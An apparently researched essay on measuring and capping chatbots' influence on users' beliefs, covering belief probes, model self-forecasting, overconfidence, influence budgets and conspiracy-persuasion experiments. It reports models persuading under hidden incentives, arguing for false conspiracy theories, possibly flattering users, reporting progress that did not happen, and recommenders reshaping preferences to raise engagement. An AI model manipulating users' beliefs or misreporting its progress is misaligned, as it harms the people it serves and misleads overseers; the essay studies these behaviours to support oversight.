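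In the human conversations, which averaged 20 turns, the probe was most accurate around turns 8 to 12, when people usually said whether they would donate. In the conversations between models, accuracy stayed low until the last few turns, when the simulated person usually decided. The probe therefore seems to detect a decision after someone has announced it, so it is more useful for finding the turning point in a transcript than for forecasting.

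Polite language also caused errors in the probe's estimates. In one conversation, the estimated probability of persuasion fell sharply when the person refused, then rose again during the friendly goodbyes. Across the human conversations, accuracy dropped after the midpoint even though the probe had more text to use. A running estimate needs to take at least some account of its earlier values, so that a closing line like "Have a nice day!" doesn't cancel out a clear refusal.

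Asking Llama directly worked about as well as the probe did at its best. The main advantage of a probe is that it adds almost no computing time, since the model computes the activations anyway, so a company could run one on every message.

The check on humans was only partial, because the persuaders were people, the outcome was a donation decision, and nobody rated a belief after each turn. Persuasion had succeeded in most of the original conversations, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write additional unsuccessful ones. If the probe can distinguish model-written text from human text, that would inflate its accuracy.

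Liu and colleagues use a different internal signal, the simulated user's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no". After each turn, their software copies the conversation and asks the simulated user three yes-or-no questions in the copy, such as whether it is now more open to the proposal. For each question, the software subtracts the probability of "no" from the probability of "yes", so probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7 give a score of 0.5. It then averages the three scores and deletes the copy. The persuader never sees the questions, and they can't influence the rest of the conversation.

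Within two or three turns, these scores separated conversations that ended in acceptance from the others. But every user was a language model, and the same model answered the questions and later made the decision. A real person can't be copied halfway through a conversation to answer such questions. A chatbot could ask a copy of itself similar questions about the user, but the answers would be its own guesses. Liu and colleagues leave open whether their results carry over to people.

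Other probes read a model's general representation of its user. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) found that probes identified four user attributes, including age and gender, more accurately than the chatbot did when asked. The chatbot sometimes answered "not specified" despite clear clues. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a way to extract a compact version of the model's representation of the user. Changing the user's apparent intentions in that representation changed whether the model refused a harmful request, so the model evidently uses it. But the method is trained on the model's own answers about the user, which may be wrong, and the paper leaves tracking over long conversations to future work.

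### Asking the user or inferring silently

PersuasionTrace measures beliefs by asking people to rate them. This is the most direct method, but asking may change the beliefs. Moore and colleagues warn that people who answer the same question repeatedly may keep their answers stable. However, in some experiments where people judge a series of facts, those who answer after every fact give more weight to the latest one than those who answer only at the end. PersuasionTrace asked everyone after every message, so researchers can't measure either effect from its data. They could do so by randomly assigning some participants to answer every turn and others only at the start and end, then comparing the final ratings.

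The wording of the question also matters. When asked "Did that change your mind?", people often say how much they agree with the statement rather than how much their view changed. Asking them to rate their agreement each time avoids this problem, as does asking what they think now and what they would have thought without the conversation.

Inferring a user's belief without asking doesn't disturb the conversation, but it is much less accurate. Even with the first rating and the finished transcript, the models tested by Shen and colleagues had a typical error of about 20 points. If ten replies together move a user by 10 points, each moves them by 1 point on average, far less than that error. Changes may be easier to estimate than levels, because errors that stay the same from turn to turn would cancel when a chatbot compares two of its estimates. Testing this would require ratings after every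 message, like those from PersuasionTrace.

Silent inference is also less open than asking. A chatbot that keeps a running estimate of someone's views on abortion or immigration is storing sensitive information that the user may not know about. If the chatbot asks instead, the user can see that it is tracking their views and can decline to answer.

A company could combine the two by asking a small random sample of users to state their belief, once each, at a random point in the conversation. The rescaling method of Sicilia and colleagues needs about 250 known outcomes, which would be 2.5% of 10,000 conversations. A similar correction could improve the silent estimates for everyone else, if the users who agree to answer resemble those who don't.

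Another option is to show users the estimate and let them correct it, which is the idea behind the dashboard in the 2024 paper. This would make the tracking visible without interrupting every turn. But seeing the number could change the belief, like the forecast labels discussed earlier. Researchers would need to test for this, for example by hiding the number from a random half of users.

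## Whether the speaker knows its effect better than an observer

A chatbot that has just written an argument has information that a reader of the transcript lacks, such as its instructions and any notes it made while deciding what to write. If that information helps predict how the user will respond, the chatbot's forecasts should be more accurate than an observer's.

The obvious test is to have a model forecast its own effect while it talks to someone, then compare the forecasts with that person's ratings. As of December 2026, no known study does this, and the closest ones each lack an essential part.

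In the PUPPET experiment, GPT-4o was both the persuader and the best of the four predictors. Shen and colleagues gave it the finished transcripts without the instructions that contained the hidden incentive, so it made its predictions as an observer, although one that writes like the persuader. The correlation between its predictions and the actual belief shifts was only about 0.02 higher than Llama's, which is roughly the sampling error of a single correlation with 1,035 people.

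GPT-4o may also just be the better forecaster. This could be tested by having it predict the results of the smaller experiment in which Gemini was the persuader. If it still came first, self-knowledge would not explain its success. But 115 conversations are too few to separate correlations this close together.

*Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026) comes closer to a live estimate. Its persuasive chatbot describes in one line what the other person believes at that point in the conversation, and another model scores the description 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it matches a reference text. This measures how well the chatbot identifies the person's current belief, but the person gives no rating and the chatbot does not forecast what its next reply will change.

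### The argument for an advantage

The argument that a persuader should make better forecasts than an observer has three premises:

1. The persuader has information that the observer lacks: what it is trying to achieve, how it plans to continue, and which replies it considered and rejected.
2. This information helps to predict the reply's effect, even for someone who has read the reply.
3. The model can use the information when it makes a forecast.

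If any of them is false, the conclusion doesn't follow.

The persuader has more information than an ordinary user. But almost all of the extra information is text, so a developer can copy the instructions, private notes and rejected drafts into a second model's prompt. The persuader's only advantage over that second model is whatever it computed without writing it down. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, uses the term "privileged access hypothesis" for the idea that a model can interpret itself using computations that outsiders can't reliably infer from its behaviour.

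Models sometimes plan without writing the plan down. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier finding that, when a model was completing a rhyming couplet, its activations already represented a possible last word for the second line by the end of the first. That plan covers only one line of verse, and it's unclear whether a chatbot has a similar plan for the next ten turns of a debate. Rejected replies are also less common than the argument assumes, because a model that writes its answer straight out has no other drafts.

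### Does the extra information help?

A user responds to the words on the screen. Let *H* be the conversation so far, *R* the new reply, *A* the persuader's aim and *Y* the user's next rating. The aim can influence the user only by changing the reply. If it also reveals nothing more about the user, then

P(Y | H, R, A) = P(Y | H, R).

Once you have read a reply, learning the speaker's aim doesn't change the best possible forecast of its effect. Suppose one chatbot recommends a premium plan because a sponsor pays for the recommendation, and another recommends the same plan in the same words because it suits the user. A user who can't tell the two apart will respond the same way to both.

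Real observers don't make the best possible forecast, so knowing the speaker's aim could still help them by drawing their attention to something in the text. An observer who knows that a chatbot has to sell a product may notice that its neutral-looking comparison leaves out the cheapest option. The benefit is probably small, though, since knowing which version of GPT-4o someone had talked to would have helped little in the PUPPET experiment.

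The persuader sometimes has information that an observer lacks. It may remember the user from earlier conversations that the observer hasn't seen. It may also have a plan for its later replies, which matters if the forecast covers the rest of the conversation. For example, a chatbot that intends to bring up a car ban again in three turns has reason to expect a larger total effect than its current reply suggests.

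Another exception is when users rate their beliefs some time after the conversation. A made-up statistic may persuade someone today but lose its effect next week if they look it up. A speaker that could tell which of its claims it had invented could forecast that loss better than an observer that believed them.

There is little reason to expect that knowing the persuader's aim and plan helps much in forecasting the immediate effect of a single reply. It could help more in forecasting the effect of a whole conversation or ratings taken later.

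### Can a model use what it knows about itself?

Researchers have mostly studied this by asking models to predict their own behaviour. The best-known experiment is by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*. It works as follows:

1. Ask a model about an imaginary situation, for example, "If you had to complete this sentence, what would be the second character of your response?"
2. Give the model the sentence in a separate conversation and record what it actually writes.
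3. Train the model on 30,000 such questions with the correct answers.
4. Train a different model on the same kind and number of examples, all about the first model.
5. Have both models predict the first model's behaviour on new tasks.

If a model predicts its own behaviour better than the other model does, it must have used something about itself that the examples didn't contain. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama's predictions of GPT-4o. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour through further training, its predictions matched the new behaviour better than the old.

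Binder and colleagues suggest that the model silently works out its answer and then reads off the second character. This would explain why models couldn't predict features of longer texts, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. A 300-word persuasive reply is also a long text, but a chatbot that has already drafted it doesn't need to predict its contents.

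The advantage also disappeared for a social behaviour. When both models predicted whether Llama would abandon an answer after a user said "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

Similarity between models, rather than introspection, may explain even the successful results. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites one group of researchers who argue that models predict other models better the more similar they are, and that every model is most similar to itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) likewise warns that differences between two models can look like introspection.

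Most later tests found no advantage for the speaker. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) had models write a sentence and then judge their own temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Other models judged it from the same text. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the models judged their own temperature no better than the other models did, and their answers followed the style of the sentence instead of the actual setting.

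Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained models to predict whether Llama 3 70B would answer exam questions correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. When the models could also see the answers, Qwen was better at judging both models' answers, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly. Similarly, the best forecaster of persuasion may be whichever model understands people best, regardless of which model wrote the reply.

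Karvonen and colleagues studied mistakes and oddities in models' responses to ordinary requests. In one example, Gemma misjudged which numbers a piece of code could produce in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables. The researchers then trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their own behaviour. A different model trained on the same data predicted these changes equally well.

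Some evidence does favour self-knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by other models, including stronger ones. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or those of a different model. Using the model's own activations gave no consistent benefit across all questions, but they point out that models tend to get the same questions right, which can hide a small advantage. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, using the model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for maths.

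The advantage on factual questions may come from a signal about whether the model has recalled a fact. Such a signal could help a model identify statistics it has invented, and so predict which changes in belief will fade. It wouldn't show whether a particular user finds those statistics convincing.

An accurate self-forecast also doesn't prove self-knowledge, since the conversation may contain all the information the model needs. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models had apparently predicted labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input predicted the labels at least as well. Singh and colleagues add that introspection would also require the model to represent its states as its own. A developer who only wants accurate forecasts doesn't need to know whether the model introspects, but does need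 to know whether a second model could make the same forecasts.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) has the most relevant results for current models. It tested models from six labs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model saw the exact questions from a behavioural test and predicted how often it would, for example, give in to pushback or lie under pressure.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
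|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, asked about themselves (averaged) | 0.35 |

Records of past behaviour didn't give the models an advantage over an outside analyst either. With its own record, a model reached an average correlation of 0.19, while the analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same record. For a developer with data on how earlier users responded to a chatbot, this suggests giving the data to the best available forecaster, whether or not that is the chatbot.

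*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on whether models have privileged access to facts about themselves mixed, which is fair for the field as a whole. But in these experiments, models answer questions about their own behaviour, where self-knowledge should help most. A user's response depends on thoughts that neither the model nor an observer can see, so any advantage the model has in forecasting persuasion is likely to be small.

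### Overconfidence

A model could also forecast its own effect less accurately than an observer would if it is too optimistic about its own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. Another copy of each model then read each solution that model wrote and estimated the chance that it was correct.

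| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

Models' estimates made before starting work separated successes from failures slightly better than estimates made after reading the solution, although the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking solution increases the model's confidence. A well-written argument might have a similar effect, leading a chatbot to judge the argument's quality instead of how this user will respond to it.

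Models were overconfident about other models' solutions as well as their own. GPT-5.2-Codex favoured its own solutions by 23 percentage points, but Gemini favoured GPT's over its own. Replacing self-forecasts with observer forecasts would therefore not remove this overconfidence.

Telling the models to look for bugs lowered their estimates. For GPT, the estimates fell about equally for good and bad solutions, so ordinary rescaling would have worked better. For Gemini and Claude, they fell more for the bad solutions, which suggests the prompt may have helped the models notice real problems. Before making a forecast, a chatbot could similarly list reasons why the user might not be persuaded.

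Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also found that every model they tested was overconfident before attempting a task, though most could rank tasks by difficulty better than chance. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks. Some models became less overconfident after seeing a record of their own successes and failures. A chatbot rarely gets such a record for persuasion, because few users report how much their beliefs changed.

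Debates between models are the closest thing so far to live self-forecasts of persuasion. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates among ten models and asked each side after every speech to bet privately on its chance of winning. The average bet rose from 73% after the opening speech to 83% after the last, although the two sides' chances can't add up to more than 100%. In 62% of the debates, both sides ended above 75%. When models debated copies of themselves and knew that their chance was exactly 50%, the average bet still rose to 57%. The debates were judged by other models, with no human audience, so the bets were not forecasts of belief change. All ten models are now old.

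A closer comparison is a robot checking whether its action had the intended effect. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that controlled an agent in simulated homes. The simulator sometimes made an action, such as opening a door, fail without an error message. The models often reported progress when nothing had changed and missed setbacks, and these mistakes made their forecasts of the final result less accurate. A chatbot that assumes each argument has worked would make the same mistake with a user who stays unconvinced or whose belief moves the other way.

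Chatbots won't necessarily overestimate how persuasive they are. Blandfort and Pawar found that models reported rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model might therefore overestimate its effect when its task is to win someone over, and underestimate it when a large effect would look like manipulation. GPT-4o's forecasts in the PUPPET experiment were slightly too low on average. The direction of the bias may depend on how the question is worded, so a correction learned with one prompt might not work with another.

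### Training on outcomes

Training can reduce overconfidence. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, to play text-based games and state at every step how likely it was to succeed. The part of the reward for accurate confidence was

1 − (c − Y)²,

where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is 1 minus the Brier score of a single forecast, and on average it is highest when the model states the true probability. If the true chance is 30%, saying 30% earns an average of 0.79, while saying 90% earns 0.43.

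In the game where the model trained by playing live, the average gap between its confidence and its actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. To see what the model had learned, Hathidara compared different tasks, and also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. The model could predict from the first step which tasks it would fail, but was much worse at telling good attempts from bad ones within the same task.

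Persuasion could follow the same pattern. A chatbot trained on users' ratings might learn which people are easy to persuade without learning which of two replies will work better on a given person. Training would also be harder than it is for a game, because a conversation with a real person doesn't automatically produce a measured result and can't be repeated many times from the same starting point.

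### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test would have two models take turns as the persuader. Each conversation would go as follows:

1. At a random point, the persuader writes two candidate replies, and the software adds a neutral one.
2. The persuader and the observers forecast the effect of each candidate compared with the neutral reply.
3. The software stores the forecasts where neither the persuader nor the user can see them, then sends one of the three replies at random.
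4. The user rates the statement immediately and again a month later.

Sealing the forecasts prevents the persuader from arguing harder to make its own forecast come true. For the same reason, the forecasts should be made by a copy of the persuader that the software deletes afterwards, and the immediate rating should be collected before any further replies. Participants would also need to agree to the procedure. In the study by Moore and colleagues, the persuader's instructions stated that participants had signed a waiver acknowledging possible deception and would get a full explanation afterwards.

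Different forecasters would test different parts of the argument.

| Forecaster | Sees the conversation and all candidates | Sees the persuader's instructions and notes |
|---|---|---|
| The persuader | Yes | Yes |
| A fresh copy of the persuader | Yes | No |
| The other model, with notes | Yes | Yes |
| The other model, without notes | Yes | No |

Comparing the other model's forecasts with and without the notes shows whether the private information is useful. If it is, and the persuader still forecasts better than the other model with the notes, the persuader may be using something that never appeared in the text. The advantage has to hold whichever model is the persuader, because a model that forecasts better in both roles is just a better forecaster.

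Conversations are most informative when the persuader and the other model disagree about which candidate reply will have the larger effect. In these conversations, the software can send the persuader's choice to half the users and the other model's choice to the rest. If the persuader predicts the effects better, its choices should have a larger average effect.

The required sample depends on how much the effects of two replies to the same person differ, which nobody seems to have measured. Suppose that one candidate is always 4 points more effective than the other, and that the persuader picks the better one in 60% of the disagreements. The other model is then right in the remaining 40%, so the persuader's choices have an average advantage of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.8 points. With a standard deviation of 22 points for individual belief shifts, as in the PUPPET experiment, the total sample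 is

4 × 7.84 × 22² / 0.8² ≈ 24,000 conversations.

The factor 7.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage at the usual 5% significance level. Other assumptions change the result a lot:

| Difference between the two replies | Persuader right in 60% of disagreements | Persuader right in 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 95,000 | 24,000 |
| 4 points | 24,000 | 5,900 |
| 8 points | 5,900 | 1,500 |

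These numbers include only conversations in which the models disagree. If they disagree in a third of conversations, getting 24,000 disagreements would take about 72,000 conversations, almost four times as many as in the June 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The other conversations would still be useful for comparing the candidates with the neutral reply, which shows whether forecasts are too high or too low overall. Measuring an average effect with a standard error of 1 point would take about 1,900 conversations, split evenly between a persuasive and a neutral reply.

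Collecting a rating just before the reply would greatly reduce the number of disagreements the experiment needs. The standard deviation of 22 points comes from whole conversations, and ratings probably vary less from one message to the next. If the standard deviation were 10 points, 4,900 disagreements would be enough instead of 24,000.

With this many participants, the delayed rating may not be able to show whether the 0.8-point advantage lasts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the advantage shrank to 40% of its size, detecting it would take about six times as many people, plus more to make up for those who don't return. The delayed rating would be more useful for checking whether forecasts of the average effect still hold a month later.

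## Capping influence with a budget

An influence budget is a limit on how far a chatbot may move a user's beliefs. Before sending a reply, the chatbot forecasts the reply's effect and adds it to a running total. If the new total would exceed the limit, the chatbot does something else, such as rewriting the reply, presenting the other side or declining to argue further. As of December 2026, influence budgets are only a proposal, and no known chatbot has one. The closest thing researchers have tested is a penalty for recommender systems, which they tried on simulated users.

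### Versions of the rule

Suppose a chatbot sends *n* replies that bear on one belief, and f₁ to fₙ are their forecast effects compared with neutral replies. A net budget of *B* points requires

|f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ| ≤ B,

so a rise and a later fall cancel out. A gross budget adds up the sizes of the effects regardless of direction:

|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₙ| ≤ B.

Both formulas assume that effects add up, although a second argument for the same conclusion may well do less than the first.

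The limit can apply to one topic or to all of them, and to one conversation or a whole month. Suppose the limit is 10 points and a user has three conversations in a month. The first is about the car ban, with forecast effects of +6, −4 and +5. The second is about basic income, with forecast effects of −6 and −2. The third returns to the car ban, with forecast effects of +4 and +3.

| Version | Highest total without a cap | First reply over the limit |
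|---|---|---|
| Net, per topic, per conversation | 8 | None |
| Gross, per topic, per conversation | 15 | Third reply of conversation 1 |
| Net, per topic, per month | 14 | First reply of conversation 3 |
| Net for each topic, summed over topics, per month | 22 | First reply of conversation 2 |

A limit per conversation is easy to get around, because the total resets whenever the user opens a new chat. A monthly limit fixes this, but the chatbot has to keep a record of the user's views. Limits per topic depend on how the topics are divided. If the car ban, parking fees and bus lanes each have their own budget, the chatbot can move a user 10 points on each. A limit across all topics avoids this, but a student using the chatbot to learn economics might use up the month's allowance in an afternoon.

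A gross budget, which counts every shift in belief, discourages balanced discussion because strong arguments on both sides can use it up even when the user ends up where they started. A net budget counts only the overall change, so it would let a chatbot move someone 10 points before an election and 10 points back afterwards, since the two shifts cancel out.

Simple addition also leaves out forgetting. If 40% of the running total carried over each month, roughly as in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the total for a chatbot that adds 10 points a month would level off at 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 points, while simple addition would give 120 after a year. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) draws on psychological models in which opinions return to a baseline after a temporary change, so people can limit their own drift by consuming less of what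 a system recommends. But nobody knows whether changes in belief fade at the same rate when a chatbot keeps repeating the argument.

The last choice is whether to budget for the expected effect or a cautious upper bound. Given the error range worked out earlier for GPT-4o's forecasts in the PUPPET experiment, a bound that the true shift exceeds only 5% of the time would be about 33 points above the forecast. With a limit of 30, the chatbot would have to stop even when it forecast no change. For the average shift across 1,000 conversations, the bound is only about 1 point above the forecast, once someone has measured and removed any bias. These figures include belief shifts the chatbot didn't cause, so the margin for its actual effect could be smaller.

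### Penalties on preference shifts

The idea of forecasting a system's influence and holding it down comes from research on recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or posts to show people. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement can do so by finding what users like, or by changing users so that they are easier to please. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to discourage the second strategy:

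1. Train a model on records of which items users saw and which they chose, so that it can infer their preferences and predict how these will change.
2. Use the model to simulate a new recommender before anyone deploys it. The recommender offers a list of items, the simulated user picks one, and the model updates its estimate of the user's preferences for the next round.
3. Compare the resulting preferences with "safe shifts", changes that the designers trust not to be especially harmful.
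4. Train the recommender to keep users engaged while staying close to the safe shifts.

The designers mark out a region they trust and treat everything outside it as suspect, so they don't have to define a harmful shift. Carroll and colleagues used two reference points: the user's initial preferences, and the "natural" preferences the user would develop if the recommender showed items at random, which approximates having no recommender.

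To measure the distance from a safe shift, they take the items a user chose and ask how much the user would have liked them under the safe preferences. Suppose someone who used to watch cooking videos now watches angry political ones for hours. Their engagement is high under their present preferences but would have been low under their old ones, so the distance is large. The recommender's training goal is

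E + ν₁E₀ + ν₂Eₙ,

where E is engagement under the user's current preferences, E₀ is engagement with the same items under the initial preferences, and Eₙ is engagement under the natural ones. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the safe shifts matter. In the experiments, all three terms counted equally.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
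| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises long-term engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty worked, but it reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%. These scores come from the simulation's true preferences, which a real company could never see. When the researchers scored the same two long-term recommenders with the learned model, it ranked them correctly but overestimated the unpenalised one's total (8.91 instead of 6.33) and understated the gap between them by almost 40%. A forecaster for chatbots could have the same problem if it learned from ordinary conversations and was then used to judge a much more manipulative system.

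The evidence has other limits. Carroll and colleagues set up the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and the method depends on a correct model of how preferences lead to choices. A chatbot company would also have less data, because users rate their beliefs far less often than they click on videos. Unlike a budget, a penalty allows any shift if the gain in engagement is large enough.

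### From penalties to limits

The first criticism came within months, when Ashton and Franklin (2022) argued in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that some people welcome a change in their preferences, and that distance from a natural shift can't separate these changes from unwelcome ones. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them. A recommender that gradually turned this person into a mushroom lover would move their preferences far from the natural shift, but in a direction they welcome. The system therefore has to know people's meta-preferences, meaning the preferences they want to have.

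Two years later, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compared eight goals that a designer could give an AI whose actions change people's preferences. One goal requires the user's preferences to develop exactly as they would if the AI did nothing. This amounts to an influence budget of zero, and in most of the paper's examples the AI could meet it only by doing nothing. The other goals also had flaws, and several rewarded influence that the user would originally have rejected.

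A budget above zero is the obvious compromise, and Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, wrote one down. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time *t* between the preferences expected with the AI and those expected under some baseline. The AI must satisfy

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time *t*.

The baseline can vary. For an educational chatbot, Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor. They present the formula as a sketch and don't test it or give values for *B* or δ. The formula concerns preferences, and a separate rule covers false beliefs, but it could also be applied to a 0–100 belief rating.

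In that case it would differ from the budgets above by adding up the gap at each moment instead of the effect of each reply. If a reply at the first of ten steps moves a user 10 points and the effect lasts, it uses 100 points of the budget, while the same reply at the last step uses 10. It is reasonable to count lasting influence as more serious, but this method also makes early replies use up much more of the budget. The second condition is meant to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap, so the chatbot could use up all of δ in one reply. Limiting the speed would require a cap on the difference between Δ(t) and Δ(t − 1).

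The formula also compares averages, so a chatbot equally likely to move a user 20 points up or 20 points down would have an expected effect of zero and use none of its budget.

### How small errors add up

A running total of forecasts also adds up their errors. GPT-4o's forecasts in the PUPPET experiment were 1.27 points too low on average. If every forecast were too low by that amount, the total after 20 conversations would be about 25 points too low. A chatbot with a limit of 30 points could then move a user by about 55 points before stopping.

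This example assumes that all 20 conversations push the same belief upwards, that the effects last and add up, and that nobody asks the user for a new rating along the way. Shen and colleagues studied only one conversation per person. Their estimate of the bias is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 2.48 points, so the hidden total could be from 1 to 50 points.

The direction of the error matters because the forecasts were too low on the rating scale, and a low forecast can overestimate influence. If a chatbot lowers a belief by 5 points and the forecast is 1.27 points too low, the forecast is a fall of 6.27 points, and the budget runs out too early. A forecaster that errs upwards overstates increases instead. Llama's forecasts were 2.8 points too high, so a chatbot that used them and had no effect on beliefs would pass a limit of 30 points in its eleventh conversation.

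Enforcing the limit could make the bias worse. If the chatbot rewrites each reply until the forecast is low enough, replies whose effect the forecaster underestimates will get through more often than others.

For a single user, random errors are an even bigger problem than bias. If each conversation adds an independent error of 20 points, the typical error after 20 conversations is 20 × √20, or 89 points, on a 100-point scale. A chatbot therefore can't use forecasts of this quality to keep a tally of its influence on one person. Averaging over 1,000 users shrinks the random error to about 3 points but leaves the bias at 25.

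Asking the user for a new rating from time to time would reset the error in the estimated belief, but it wouldn't show how much of the change came from the chatbot. To measure that, a company could give a random group of users a version that avoids persuasion, as Velez and colleagues did with their unmodified chatbot, and compare the groups every month. This would measure average influence without any forecasts. The forecasts would then be useful mainly for the weeks between measurements and for topics the survey left out.

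### Large changes that help and small ones that harm

Even a perfectly measured budget has a more basic problem: the size of a belief change is a poor indicator of whether it is harmful. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and then talked with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. Fact-checking software rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

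| Model | Belief shift when arguing against the theory | Belief shift when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

There was no control group, because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change in people who talked about something else. For most of the models, a budget would restrict the true case and the false case about equally. With the instruction to be accurate, it would do worse, because a limit of 10 points would cut off the average correction, at 11.0 points, and allow the average misleading conversation, at 4.6.

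Very large changes in belief were also more often corrections. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory lowered their belief in it by at least 40 points, while 7% of those who heard the case for it raised their belief by that much.

A gross budget could even stop a chatbot from reversing harm it had caused. After the first experiment, a second conversation corrected the false claims participants had heard in favour of their theory. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 below where it had started, so the two conversations together moved them by 33 points. A gross limit of 20 points would have ended the correction a third of the way through. A net budget avoids this because a move back towards the starting point lowers the total.

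A single limit for everyone would also affect people unevenly. Costello and colleagues estimated how much a participant's belief would differ depending on which of the two versions of the chatbot they talked to. The difference was 17.5 points for the least persuadable quarter of people and 39.1 for the most persuadable quarter. People who trusted AI more moved further in both directions, and frequent users of AI moved less, while age, race and politics had no reliable effect. A fixed budget would protect trusting users most from false arguments, but the chatbot would also have to stop correcting their false beliefs soonest.

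Telling the model to be accurate separated good influence from bad better than any cap on the size of belief change could, and it required no forecast of that change. The instruction cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by roughly two thirds and left the effect of arguing against one about the same. With this instruction, GPT-4o didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to, and often argued against it instead. Even without the instruction, GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to, and belief in those theories fell by 14 points on average.

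### Comparing a chatbot with a deliberative poll

Conspiracy theories are a convenient test because most of them are false. Questions such as tax reform have no set of correct answers to check against, so we need a different standard for which changes in belief are acceptable. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes using deliberative polls. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens state their views, read balanced material, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then state their views again.

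The researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American polls, on subjects ranging from voting rules to how chatbots should behave. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned about three quarters of them to discuss a set of these proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The rest talked with a model about travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone.

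Support for a proposal tended to move in the same direction after the chatbot conversations as it had in the polls. The travel conversations showed no such pattern. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants rated GPT-5 as less accurate and less enjoyable than most of the others.

The match was partial. People's opinions moved closer together in the polls, and so did the average positions of Democrats and Republicans, but neither happened with the chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the models told users what they wanted to hear, but didn't test this.

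People's ratings moved by an average of 9 points out of 100 on the political questions and 13 on the questions about AI, regardless of direction. Some of that movement is noise, but a simple budget that strictly limited belief shifts would interrupt many ordinary policy discussions that moved people much as a deliberative poll would.

A budget *B* could limit the difference between a chatbot's average effect on support for a proposal, *c*, and the average change in the poll, *d*, so that |c − d| ≤ B. Suppose deliberation raises support by 8 points. A chatbot that also raises it by 8 uses none of its budget, one that raises it by 20 uses 12, and one that lowers it by 8 uses 16. A chatbot that has no effect uses 8, which may seem unfair, so a company might count only effects that go beyond the poll's change or in the opposite direction.

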